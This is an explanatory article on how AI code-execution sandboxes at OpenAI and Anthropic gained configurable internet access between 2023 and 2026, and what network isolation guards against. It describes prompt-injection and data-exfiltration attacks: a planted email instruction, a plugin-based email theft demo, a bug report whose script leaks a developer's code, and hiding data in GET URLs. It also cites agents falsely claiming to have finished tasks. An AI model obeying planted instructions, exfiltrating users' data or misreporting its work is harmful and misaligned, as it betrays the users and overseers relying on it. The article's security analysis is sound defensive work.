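# How hosted AI code execution gained internet access, 2023 to 2025

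## How a code sandbox is cut off from the internet or connected to it

Hosted code execution lets an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude write a program, run it on the provider's servers and use the output in its answer. A language model on its own produces only text, but with somewhere to run code it can also total a column of figures exactly, draw a chart or turn a spreadsheet into a PDF.

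When OpenAI announced code execution for ChatGPT in March 2023, under the name Code Interpreter, the code ran with no connection to the internet. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered products in which code written by the model could reach some of the internet, or nearly all of it if the customer chose. ChatGPT's ordinary data analysis tool still could not make web requests in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. The companies loosened the restriction mostly in newer products, and they did it in different ways.

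### From a prompt to a file

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of household spending and asks for a chart of the monthly totals. The model writes a short Python program to add up each month's spending and draw the chart. The assistant's software sends the program to a container, a packaged and usually temporary Linux environment on the provider's servers, which already holds a copy of the spreadsheet. The program runs there, and the model receives whatever it printed, including any error messages. OpenAI's developer guide *Code Interpreter* explains that if the program fails, the model can rewrite it and try again until it works. The finished program saves the chart as an image file in the container, and the user gets a link to download it.

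The container is temporary. In the version that OpenAI sells to developers, it expires after 20 minutes without use, and its contents are lost.

A container used in this way is called a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. A sandbox is useful to the provider because nobody has reviewed the code before it runs. If a faulty program deletes every file it finds, it will delete only the files in the sandbox. Limits on what the code can contact are separate from limits on files and memory. Blocking the code from the internet altogether is called network isolation.

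An isolated sandbox can take in a spreadsheet and return a chart because the provider's software connects to the sandbox and carries files in and out, while code inside the sandbox cannot open a connection to anything outside. The blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) describes exploring ChatGPT's container from the inside by asking ChatGPT to run commands there. The container held a small web server, and a machine elsewhere in OpenAI's systems connected to it. The server's code had functions for receiving uploaded files, running Python and returning files. From inside the container, domain name lookups failed, and so did requests sent directly to numerical internet addresses. Even the machine that sent in the code did not accept a connection back.

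A sandbox's internet access can also change during a task. Codex, a software engineering agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025, works on a copy of the user's code in a cloud container. Each task starts with a setup phase, in which scripts chosen by the user install the software the project needs, with internet access. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for the launch, the connection is then turned off before the model begins to act. OpenAI's later guide, *Agent approvals & security*, describes the same two-phase design, with the model's phase offline unless the user decides otherwise. A Codex container may therefore contain newly downloaded software even though the model has never had internet access.

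### Five network settings

Egress is the traffic that leaves a sandbox. A common way to control it is a proxy, a server that all this traffic must pass through and that can refuse requests. How much the proxy does depends on the setting.

When a sandbox has no internet access, a firewall blocks every outgoing connection, and the code can use only the files and software already in the container. Simon Willison, a software developer who has tested most hosted code execution products on his blog, described an example in April 2023 in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*. He wanted a Python package that the container lacked. The code could not download it, so he fetched the files on his own computer and uploaded them to the chat.

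An internal mirror removes that chore without opening a route to the outside. Programmers normally install packages from a package registry, a public store of reusable code such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. With a mirror, the provider points the installation tools at a proxy server inside its own network, which supplies the packages. Other outgoing requests still fail. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) describes this arrangement in ChatGPT in January 2026. The container could not make outbound requests, but commands to install packages worked because its configuration sent the installers to an internal OpenAI address. One variable in that configuration gave the network type as "caas_packages_only".

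An allowlist, which names the only internet domains the sandbox may contact, goes further because it lets the code exchange traffic with sites that other people run. The proxy forwards a request only if its destination is on the list and refuses it otherwise. Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, saw both outcomes on the day Anthropic launched Claude's file creation feature. Requests to two test sites returned error 403 ("forbidden"), while a package from PyPI installed successfully. This check controls where traffic may go, but not what the code sends to an approved site or who can read it there.

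Providers can also restrict the type of request. A GET request is meant to fetch something, such as a web page, while a POST request is meant to send something, such as a completed form. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional Codex setting that permits GET and two related types, HEAD and OPTIONS, and blocks POST and the other types that send or change data. To enforce such a rule, a proxy has to read the request type as well as the destination. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must be able to decrypt it, which the provider can arrange because it controls the container.

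Code that can only fetch web pages can still send data out, because a web address can itself contain data. If code requests a page whose address ends in "balance=2140", whoever runs that site receives the figure 2140, even if the page does not exist. In its March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI wrote that limiting ChatGPT's first browsing tool to GET requests "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain safety risks.

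Under open access, the proxy forwards all requests, or all except those to a list of banned sites. Codex offers this as "All (unrestricted)". Organisations using Claude can choose "All domains", which blocks only the sites on a legal blocklist. Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude* describes this setting as the riskiest option.

Users can combine some of these settings. A Codex user, for example, can allow every domain but only requests that fetch data, or allow all types of request but only to a few approved domains. A buyer therefore doesn't learn much from being told only that a product "has internet access".

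### The code's connection and the assistant's other tools

An assistant can browse the web while its code stays offline, because the browsing and the code run in different places even though the user sees one chat window. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter alongside a browsing tool that ran in its own isolated service. ChatGPT could use that tool to look up the latest Oscars, but a Python program in the Code Interpreter container could not have loaded the same web pages.

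The tools can also pass data to each other. In January 2026 Willison asked ChatGPT to show air quality in Los Angeles over the previous 20 years. The assistant found a spreadsheet on the web, a separate download tool copied it into the container, and Python code analysed it there without contacting any website. When Willison had ChatGPT make up an address with extra data attached, the download tool refused it because it had not come up earlier in the conversation. Claude's tools were similarly divided when file creation launched. Its web search and page-fetching tools worked outside the container, so the container's allowlist did not restrict them.

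Connectors are another route. They give an assistant access to a user's accounts on other services, such as Google Drive or email. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Anthropic warns organisations that MCP connections can still communicate when the sandbox's network access is off, and advises them to assess those connections separately.

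ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, combined a visual browser for operating websites, a terminal (a command line where the model runs code) and connectors to the user's accounts. Only the terminal had tight network limits. OpenAI wrote in its safety document for the launch, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), that attacks through hidden instructions could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools at once.

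### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Those attacks are called prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in a web page, file or other content that the model is likely to read, and the instructions divert the model from what its user asked. Willison coined the term by analogy with an older attack on databases. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the weakness to how language models take in text. The user's request and the web page's content end up in a single sequence, and the model cannot reliably decide which instructions to follow based on where they came from.

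Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their email to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward any password reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. If the assistant complies, the stranger can break into the user's accounts, and the user may see only a normal summary. This transfer of private data to someone who should not have it is called data exfiltration.

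Such a theft is possible when one system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta". In the example, these are the inbox, the stranger's message and the ability to forward mail. An assistant that could read the inbox but not send data might still try to follow the instruction, but it couldn't send the passwords out.

No code ran in that example, so a sandbox's network setting would have made no difference. The setting matters when code in the sandbox could send the data out. Suppose the user uploads the household spreadsheet along with a document containing the hidden instruction, which this time directs the model to write a program that sends the spreadsheet to the attacker's server. The program can succeed if the sandbox has open internet access, but it fails to connect if the sandbox is offline. An allowlist or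 a GET-only rule gives partial protection, depending on which sites and requests remain available. Even full isolation addresses only the theft. A successful injection can also lead to a wrong answer or an action the user never wanted, as OpenAI pointed out for ChatGPT agent, and neither requires the code to have a connection.

### Product names and launch settings

The names of these products don't reliably indicate what they do. OpenAI renamed Code Interpreter "Advanced Data Analysis" within months, as Pluralsight's *ChatGPT's Code Interpreter is now Advanced Data Analysis* (2023) reported, but its developer documentation still uses the old name. "Codex" first referred to a 2021 language model, and it is also the name of a command-line program that people run on their own machines. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, had to clarify that the internet setting introduced in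 June 2025 belonged to the cloud agent.

Anthropic's naming was no clearer. The "Analysis tool" of October 2024 ran JavaScript in the user's own browser, so it was not hosted code execution. Its server-side replacement appeared in Claude's settings as "Upgraded file creation and analysis", and Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) presented it as a way to produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Willison called it Claude's version of Code Interpreter.

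The dates and network settings at launch were these. They apply to the code in the sandbox, not to the assistant's other tools.

| Launch | Date | Network setting for the code at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter | 23 March 2023 | No access |
| Codex | 16 May 2025 | No access after the setup phase |
| Codex with internet access | 3 June 2025 | Off by default; users could switch it on |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | GET requests only, for images and certain datasets |
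| Claude file creation | 9 September 2025 | Allowlist, enforced by a proxy |

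## The case for running code offline

OpenAI kept Code Interpreter offline to prevent the model's code from having "unintended side-effects in the real world", which it described in the March 2023 announcement as its main concern in connecting a model to a programming tool. It ran the Python interpreter in a "firewalled" environment and capped the computing resources each session could use. OpenAI conceded that blocking internet access made the sandbox less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff".

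Unintended side-effects include accidents as well as attacks. If a user asks for a program that checks whether the links on a web page still work, a faulty loop might request the same page thousands of times a minute. With internet access, the program could overload someone's website before anyone had read the code. In an offline sandbox, the requests fail and the program produces an error message. The provider doesn't have to work out which programs are dangerous, because the firewall blocks internet access for all of them.

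The word "initial" also suggested that OpenAI might later connect the interpreter to the internet. OpenAI was releasing its plugins, the tools that ChatGPT could call on, to a small group from a waitlist to study how people used them and what went wrong. It did not say what it would need to learn before connecting the interpreter.

### A useful tool without a connection

The lack of internet access did little to limit the work OpenAI had in mind for its code interpreter. In its first user studies, the company had found the interpreter especially useful for solving mathematical problems, analysing and charting data, and converting files between formats. These tasks usually need only the user's file and some standard software, and both can be in the container before the code runs.

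On 6 July 2023 OpenAI began giving Code Interpreter to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. It expected the rollout to take a week, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Pastis (2023), in *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’...*, reported the reaction of Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had been using the tool through early access. Mollick had given it data on superheroes, which it cleaned and merged before building a model to predict a hero's powers from other characteristics. "I would not do a data project without Code Interpreter at this point," he wrote. He found fewer errors than he would expect from a human analyst, though he thought human supervision was still vital.

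Mollick attributed part of the improvement to the code actually running, so that the answer no longer depends only on the model's prediction of a plausible answer. That benefit doesn't require internet access. His experience is good evidence that the offline version was worth having, but he was one enthusiast doing work that suited an offline tool. It can't show how often other people ran into the tool's limits, which some were already finding ways around.

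OpenAI kept the code offline but made it easier to upload files. In August 2023 it let users analyse several uploaded files together, and in May 2024 it let them add files directly from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive.

### The objection about Zapier

OpenAI isolated only one of the tools it announced in March 2023. Third-party plugins let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and one of the first came from Zapier, whose software passes data and instructions between apps. New Atlas' *ChatGPT can now access the internet and run the code it writes* described the Zapier plugin as a gateway to about 5,000 apps, including Gmail, Google Sheets and Salesforce.

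The day after the announcement, davidad (2023), an AI safety researcher, pointed out on Twitter that OpenAI had disabled the interpreter's internet access on the grounds that AI-generated code should not directly affect the world, yet had also partnered with Zapier so that ChatGPT could "execute over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps".

The two decisions are hard to reconcile. A fraudulent email does the same harm whether a Python program or a plugin sends it. If a program written by the model is too risky to connect to the internet, then a request to Zapier written by the same model looks risky too. The blog post *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* made a similar complaint that the sandbox's restrictions held only if nobody used a different plugin to get around them.

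In its announcement, OpenAI called third-party plugins "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". It had also limited its own browsing tool to GET requests, which ruled out "transactional" operations such as submitting a form. ChatGPT could therefore reach the outside world only through routes designed for it.

A plugin's developer publishes a list of operations, such as searching for a restaurant table or adding an item to a to-do list, and ChatGPT chooses from that list. The user decides which plugins to enable. Each request goes to the developer's server, which can refuse it or ask the user to confirm. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the plugin developer Saif described how Zapier sent users to its website to approve each request, and complained that this made the plugin worse to use. By contrast, a program with an open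 connection can contact any address and send whatever data it can find, with no fixed list of operations and nobody asking the user to confirm.

Releasing the tools separately also gave OpenAI some control. Its release notes listed browsing, Code Interpreter and third-party plugins as three experimental models. This suggests that a program's results could not pass straight to Zapier and that the user would have had to copy them from one chat to another. Separate tools were also easier to withdraw. On 3 July 2023, OpenAI turned off browsing because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page when a user asked for it. The wider release of Code Interpreter still went ahead soon afterwards, and browsing did not start to return until late September.

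OpenAI had less reason to be confident that the designed routes were safe. Its red team, testers asked to look for dangerous behaviour, found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. In May 2023, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) reported a working demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a web page caused ChatGPT to leak a user's private email through two plugins, one of them Zapier's. By August, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) was advertising a plugin that gave ChatGPT a code sandbox with internet access, which OpenAI had left out of its own.

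OpenAI had a sound reason to isolate the interpreter, because an open internet connection would have had fewer checks than any plugin. But davidad was right that isolating it did not protect users from ChatGPT's actions in general. OpenAI intended plugins to act at a user's "explicit request", and a successful prompt injection makes the model act on somebody else's request.

There was also an argument that neither decision mattered much, since developers could already use OpenAI's API, the interface it sells for connecting its models to other programs. One person replying to davidad asked what plugins made possible that the API had not. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* took the point seriously, but argued that plugins would give these capabilities to people who couldn't program and would encourage them to trust the results. That argument also supports keeping Code Interpreter offline, because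 many ChatGPT users will never have thought about a feature's network settings, whereas a developer who connects a model to the internet has chosen to do so.

### Three risks in the Codex system card

Codex had none of these side routes when it launched in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) stated that the agent could not access external websites, APIs or other services while it worked. It had a copy of the user's repository (a project's collection of code) from the hosting site GitHub and returned proposed changes. Davidad's objection is therefore much weaker against Codex than it was against ChatGPT.

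OpenAI made its fullest case for isolation in *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document it published with Codex. The document covers four risks: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the agent, prompt injections that redirect it, and false claims that it has finished a task. OpenAI listed network sandboxing as a defence against the first three. It used training for the fourth, because a firewall can't make an agent honest about its work. In tests where the agent could not complete the task, it correctly admitted this in 85% of cases, up from 15%.

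OpenAI said isolation prevents harmful uses such as interactive hacking and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Both require a connection to the target. Isolation doesn't stop a user from asking Codex to write malicious software, downloading the result and running it somewhere else. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, and it refused 97% of them in a large synthetic test and 98% in a smaller set written by policy experts. Automated monitors also looked for users who were trying to get malware or breaking other rules.

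Unlike the other two risks, this one comes from the user. A network limit protects other people from a malicious user only if that user can't turn it off, and at launch Codex users couldn't turn theirs off.

The second risk is that the agent makes a mistake, which can cause much more damage with an internet connection. OpenAI's examples were an agent that accidentally sends so many requests that they resemble an attack, and one that destroys data in a remote database. The data loss could happen if a project's settings contain the address of a company's live database and its test script begins by emptying the tables. If the agent runs the tests offline, the script fails to connect and the data survives. Isolation does not stop the agent from writing insecure code, or keep that code out of the finished product.

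Isolation protects against prompt injection in two ways. An offline agent can't look up documentation or search for an error message, so it never sees instructions hidden on the web pages it would otherwise have read. If it follows a hidden instruction from another source, it still can't send the user's code to the attacker or delete anything in an outside database.

OpenAI identified three other ways for an instruction to reach the agent: the connected repository, its dependencies (the packages the project relies on) and the environment the user had set up. These gaps are substantial because an open-source project may contain files from hundreds of contributors, and its dependencies may contain files from thousands more. Any of these people could leave an instruction in a comment or a documentation file, where the agent might read it during ordinary work.

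An agent that follows an injected instruction could add a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished software, which the card lists among the possible harms. The backdoor would then leave the sandbox with the rest of the agent's work. *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (Matin, 2025), a talk by a member of the Codex team, described a similar danger with packages. An agent might add a package whose name differs by one character from the intended one, and that package might later run on a machine with far more access than the sandbox had.

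For protection at this point, OpenAI relied on the user to inspect Codex's work before accepting it. Codex showed which lines it had changed, kept a log of its commands and cited the relevant parts of that log in its summary. This protection depended on how well the user inspected the work, and Matin acknowledged that coding agents were producing so much code that reviewing it had become a problem in itself.

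### Why setup was online and the model was not

Codex had internet access during its setup phase, though not while the model was working, so that it could install a project's dependencies. A project usually won't run without them, and an agent that can't run the project can't test its own changes. Josh Ma of the Codex team, interviewed on launch day for Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, expected installing dependencies to account for perhaps 95% of what users did with their setup scripts.

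The container has internet access during setup but not once the model takes control, because different parties choose the commands in the two phases. During setup, the container runs a script that the user chose beforehand. The script may download a file containing a hidden instruction, but the instruction has no effect because no model is reading the file. Once the model is in control, it chooses each command based on what it has just read, so a stranger's text can influence its choice.

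OpenAI's later guide to Codex security describes a similar rule for passwords and other secrets that users add to a cloud environment. Setup scripts can use these secrets, for example to download a private package, but the system removes them before the model starts so that the model can't reveal them.

Setup carries its own risks because some packages run code when a user installs them, so a malicious package could steal a secret without any help from a model. Software developers faced that danger long before coding agents, and isolating the model does not address it. Packages may also contain text that the model reads later, which is why OpenAI counted dependencies among the remaining routes for prompt injection.

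### What the 0.98 score measured

OpenAI also trained codex-1, the model behind Codex, to ignore instructions planted in the coding environment. In a test designed for Codex, the model ignored 98% of these attacks.

The card gives two examples of the attacks. In one, the planted text was meant to make the model abandon its coding task, and in the other, to make it do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. These are reasonable tests of whether planted text can redirect the model at all. A real thief would probably be less obvious, perhaps presenting the theft as a routine debugging step that uploads a file. Ma said in the Latent Space interview that Codex had also resisted certain attempts to extract data, but he gave no figures. OpenAI did not report how many attacks the test contained or whether the attackers could adjust their wording after a failure.

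Even taken at face value, a score of 0.98 means some attacks can still succeed. If each planted instruction had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because an instruction that fails in one wording will often fail in similar ones. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it on other people.

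Isolation still works when the model fails. If codex-1 followed one of those fifty instructions and tried to upload the user's code, the upload would not go through. Matin argued more generally that training a model to recognise suspicious instructions helps, but that the most "deterministic and authoritative" control is one that the surrounding system imposes, which blocks the forbidden connection whatever the model does. He called the original Codex arrangement, in which the model works in an isolated container and then proposes changes for review, "practically as safe as you can get". That seems fair for attacks that need a connection. The main exceptions are the backdoor and the misnamed package, which a reviewer has to catch.

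### More freedom inside the sandbox

Isolation also allowed OpenAI to give the agent more freedom inside the container. A coding agent may run dozens of commands in one task. If any of them could do serious damage, a person has to approve each one, and Matin said nobody wants to click "approve" every time the agent lists the files in a folder. With the network disabled, he said, people can leave the agent to work for as long as possible. Alexander Embiricos, who worked on the product with Ma, told Latent Space that part of the original idea was to let the model do more without stopping for permission, which led the team to give it its own computer.

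Although OpenAI accepted some loss of function for safety, there was also a strong practical argument for keeping the agent offline, since it was meant to work alone for up to half an hour. An agent with internet access could look things up, but it would need either more supervision or more trust.

The Codex team didn't present isolation as permanent, though. Ma said they had cut off internet access because "we still don't fully understand" what an agent would do when left to act in its own environment. He added that the safety tests had gone well but many risks remained, and that he hoped to allow access to certain domains later. Embiricos said that many people had already asked for some form of network access.

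Outside OpenAI, the blog post *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing* took a similar view of the system card, saying that network sandboxing "does the job for now" against prompt injection. But it complained that the lack of web access made some problems harder for the agent to diagnose and test. It also noted reports that Codex struggled when it needed a new package partway through a task, after the connection had closed. Eighteen days after the launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access for the agent.

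## The case for letting users switch internet access on: Codex cloud tasks

On 3 June 2025, OpenAI let Codex users keep the internet connection on while the agent works on a cloud task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that access was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs", and that people should read about the risks and use it "when it makes sense". Willison reproduced the statement on his blog the same day.

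OpenAI had kept Codex offline for everyone in May, but now it let users turn on internet access, which stayed off by default. It also opened Codex to ChatGPT Plus subscribers that day, so many people got the agent and the internet setting together. Plus, Pro and Team users got the setting first, and OpenAI expected to offer it to Enterprise customers later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI enhances agentic AI development with improvements to Codex* (2025).

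### What the connection was for

OpenAI announced that Codex could use internet access to "install dependencies, upgrade packages, run tests that need external resources, and more", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*.

Users could already install packages during the setup phase, but only the ones they had thought of in advance. If a developer asks Codex to add PDF export to a program, the agent may discover halfway through that the project has no package for making PDFs. Without internet access, it can either write untested code for the missing package or try to build a substitute. OpenAI later gave this situation as its main example of why the agent needed a connection.

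Upgrading a package raises a similar problem. The new version may rename a function the project uses, so the agent has to install it, run the tests, fix whatever broke and perhaps try an older version instead. A setup script can't easily do this, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Some tests also contact a service outside the project. In *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*, McKay gave the example of scripts that need a staging server, a private copy of a website or service where developers try out changes before release. Without a connection, these tests fail whether or not the new code is correct, so the agent can't use them to check it.

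The argument for letting developers choose which sites Codex can reach is stronger for tests than for packages. Installing and upgrading packages mostly means fetching files from a few well-known registries, and OpenAI could have met much of that need with an internal mirror, like the one ChatGPT's container had by January 2026. Tests may run against a staging server whose address only the developer knows, and testing an order form there means submitting an order, which usually takes a POST request.

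Tests are also where a mistake could do the most damage. A test script that tries to empty the wrong database fails harmlessly offline, but it can succeed once the developer has allowed access to the database's address.

Tests that need a stored password to log in won't work while the model is running, because Codex removes stored secrets before the model starts. A developer could get around this by putting the password in a project file, but then the model could read it and an attacker could try to steal it through prompt injection.

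### A switch, a list and a limit on requests

The setting belongs to an environment, the saved configuration that Codex uses for a project's tasks. A developer can therefore connect one project to the internet and leave another offline. After switching access on, the developer chooses which domains the agent may contact:

- "None" starts with an empty allowlist, to which the developer adds domains. Despite its name, it doesn't turn internet access off.
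- "Common dependencies" starts with a list that OpenAI maintains, and the developer can add to it.
- "All (unrestricted)" allows every domain.

Users can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, whichever of the three lists they choose. A screenshot on Willison's blog shows the settings page with the preset list and this limit selected, above a warning about prompt injection and stolen code.

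The preset contains 71 domains. Many belong to package registries, including those for Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust and PHP. Others belong to Linux distributions, container registries, and code-hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab. The list also includes google.com, microsoft.com, oracle.com and azure.com, which belongs to Microsoft's cloud computing business.

The preset list is so long because it has to suit everyone. A simple Python project might need only pypi.org and pythonhosted.org, where the package files are stored, but the preset would also let its agent contact the registries for Ruby and Haskell. OpenAI acknowledged that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error" and offered the preset to spare developers that work.

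Willison thought that OpenAI's approach "looks sensible", because access was off by default and people who turned it on could use an allowlist. He cautioned that any of the 71 domains "might turn out to host a surprise exfiltration vector", a way to get stolen data out. A trustworthy company's site can still pose this risk if a stranger can use some part of it to collect data, and anyone can open an account on GitHub, for example. Willison therefore thought it wise to limit the types of request as well.

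PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) is less favourable. It rates an allowlist that the developer builds as medium risk, the preset as high and unrestricted access as critical. One reason it gives is that attackers know many people will use the preset, so a way to leak data through one of its domains would work against all of them. PromptArmor is a security company that advises businesses on these settings, so it has some interest in stressing the dangers, but this point holds regardless, because a list of three domains chosen for one project gives an attacker fewer domains to exploit, and most attackers won't know what is on it.

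### The leak in OpenAI's own documentation

OpenAI's documentation illustrates the danger with a bug report. In OpenAI's example, a developer sends Codex a link to a GitHub bug report and asks it to fix the problem. The report describes a script that produces an error and contains a request to run the script and provide the output. The script sends the developer's latest code change to an outside server. Codex runs it, and the attacker receives the change.

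This attack is more realistic than the one in the May system card that tried to make the model answer "HACKED!". Programmers often start on a bug by running the code that is supposed to cause it, so the request gives the model little reason for suspicion. Codex-1 had ignored 98% of the attacks in OpenAI's test, but the documentation describes this one as succeeding.

The outcome depends on the developer's settings. OpenAI's example uses a POST request to a site that isn't on the preset list, so the settings would affect it as follows.

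| Setting | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|
| Internet access off | Codex can't open the link, so it never reads the report |
| Common dependencies | Codex can read the report on GitHub, but can't contact the outside server |
| All domains, with only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Codex can read the report, but can't send the POST request |
| All domains and all request types | The code leaks |

This particular attack works only with the loosest combination of settings. An attacker who expected the preset domain list or the limit on requests could rewrite the script to use an approved domain or to hide the data in the URL of a GET request.

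OpenAI also warned about malware, insecure code and "content with license restrictions". Even without an attacker, an agent that can search for solutions online might copy code whose licence doesn't permit the developer's intended use, and the developer could publish it without noticing. OpenAI recommended allowing only the domains and request types a project needs, and always reviewing Codex's work and its log.

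### Why leave the decision to the developer?

The best argument for user control is that developers know things about their projects that OpenAI doesn't. For example, a volunteer may maintain a free weather forecast program whose code is already public and whose tests need access to one public weather service. A programmer at a bank may have confidential code and tests that run offline. A single rule for both would either prevent the volunteer's agent from running its tests or expose the bank to unnecessary risk.

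OpenAI made a version of this argument in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the safety document for the new GPT-5-Codex model, published on 15 September 2025. The company described the original offline launch as a "cautious approach" that reduced risks while it gathered feedback. Users had since told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to decide how much access to give the agent. OpenAI concluded that this choice was "necessary to unlock a number of use cases".

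However, the volunteer knows that the program needs the weather service, but may not know whether an attacker could use that service to pass on stolen data. Public code doesn't make a project safe either. Strangers can usually post bug reports on an open-source project, which gives them an easy way to put instructions in front of the agent. A backdoor in a popular free program could also harm everyone who installs it.

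There is also little evidence of how well users understood the risks. OpenAI did not report how many people it heard from, what it asked them or how many later chose unrestricted access. People who write to a company about network settings probably know more about them than most users do, and the new Plus subscribers had not used Codex before the setting became available.

Some reactions were less careful than the ones OpenAI described. The setting disappeared from some Plus and Pro accounts in late June 2025, and users complained on OpenAI's forum in a thread called *Codex missing internet access controls*, wondering whether it was a bug or OpenAI had withdrawn the feature from cheaper plans. The setting soon came back, but OpenAI didn't explain in the thread what had happened. One user then complained about the separate command-line version of Codex, writing that when asked to grant itself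 internet access, "it should just get it". One comment isn't much evidence about users in general. But if an agent could grant itself access, a hidden instruction might cause it to do so, which is why the switch has to be outside the agent's control.

Only the developer chooses an agent's network settings, but that choice can also harm other people, such as the owner of a website that the agent floods with requests.

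### What happened to the defences OpenAI described in May

OpenAI had called the network sandbox "a critical layer of defense" in the May system card and listed it as a mitigation for three of the four risks it examined. A user who switches on unrestricted access gives up that layer, leaving weaker defences against each of those three risks.

Isolation had previously prevented Codex from attacking a website directly, whatever the user asked. An allowlist does little to stop a malicious user who can add the target to it. OpenAI still had its monitoring for abuse and the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

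OpenAI had relied on both isolation and user review to guard against the agent's own mistakes. When Codex was offline, a user could inspect everything before it had any effect outside the container. With a connection, the agent can delete a remote database or send thousands of requests during the task, and the user finds out from the log afterwards. Review can still catch a bad change to the code, but it can't undo what the agent has already done on another computer.

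Internet access restores two prompt injection risks that isolation had reduced. The agent can read hostile web pages, and it can send data out if it obeys them. OpenAI could still rely on the model's resistance to such attacks, and the container still kept the agent away from files on the user's own computer. But the container holds the user's code, which the attack described in OpenAI's documentation steals.

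Users who left internet access off kept the protections described in the May card, and developers who allowed only one package registry kept most of them. But OpenAI had argued in May that isolation was valuable because it still worked when the model failed. From June, how well it worked also depended on what access the user allowed.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new safety assessment with the change. In a note added to the launch announcement on 3 June, OpenAI directed readers to the changelog and the documentation. The documentation explained the risks clearly but contained no test results. OpenAI did not update the May card either. A year later, the page where OpenAI (2025) had published it still described containers "with no internet access".

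OpenAI may well have done more safety work than it published. Josh Ma of the Codex team told Latent Space in May that the policy would change "as we build out the right systems to support that". The allowlist and the limit on requests may have been those systems. But Ma had talked about giving the agent limited access to certain domains or repositories, and the June settings also let users give it access to the entire internet. OpenAI didn't explain what it had learned in 18 days that justified this.

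### Configurable access as a safeguard

The GPT-5-Codex card appeared more than three months after users could first connect the agent to the internet. In its introduction, OpenAI listed "configurable network access" among the product's safety measures, alongside the sandbox, whereas in May the safety measure had been that the agent had no internet connection.

A configurable connection is a safeguard compared with giving every user unrestricted access, because it is off by default and people who need access can limit it. But it loosens the restrictions of the product OpenAI launched in May. In the card, OpenAI warned that enabling access could lead to prompt injection, leaked credentials and licensing problems. It advised users to review outputs carefully and allow only trusted domains and "safe HTTP methods".

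OpenAI also wrote that network calls and web search had created more places where Codex might encounter hostile text, which could now be in websites, documentation and search results as well as in the user's code. The new model did no better on the prompt injection test, scoring 0.98, the same as codex-1 in May. OpenAI gave the same two examples of attacks and did not report whether the model had internet access during the test.

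GPT-5-Codex did improve at refusing malware requests. It refused every one in a test set written by OpenAI's policy experts, compared with 98% for codex-1. Refusals matter more when the agent can connect to other computers, because isolation no longer stops an attack that the model agrees to carry out. But a model that refuses every request in a fixed set might still agree to one that is worded differently.

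In December 2025, Willison (2025) noticed that OpenAI had quietly renamed the product, in *Codex cloud is now called Codex web*. Cloud tasks still had their original network default in mid-2026, when OpenAI's security guide labelled network access "Elevated Risk".

### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published in May 2026, describes how OpenAI's own employees use Codex. The company does not give the agent "open-ended outbound access" (OpenAI, 2026). Its policy allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample settings allow OpenAI's own sites and a Microsoft login page, and block Pastebin, a site where people can post text. For web searches, Codex uses results that OpenAI has stored instead of fetching live pages.

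Administrators set these requirements, and employees can't override them. OpenAI also logs the connections its proxy allows or refuses, and its security staff can check these logs when Codex does something unusual. A second AI agent can approve some requests, including those it considers low-risk, so a person doesn't have to approve every exception.

This policy applies to the versions of Codex that run on employees' own computers, and OpenAI did not describe its settings for cloud tasks. An employee's computer may hold far more than one project's code, so stricter rules make sense there. OpenAI's code is also unusually valuable to thieves. So the policy doesn't prove that OpenAI thinks its customers are wrong to give a cloud container unrestricted internet access when it holds no secrets.

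OpenAI's internal policy weakens the argument that the individual developer is the best person to decide about internet access. OpenAI's employees know their projects and understand coding agents as well as anyone, yet administrators set the limits for them. The policy also lets Codex ask for approval to contact an unfamiliar site. OpenAI's documentation for cloud tasks doesn't offer this option, so a developer setting up a task has to decide in advance which sites to allow.

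## The case for allowing only certain requests: ChatGPT agent

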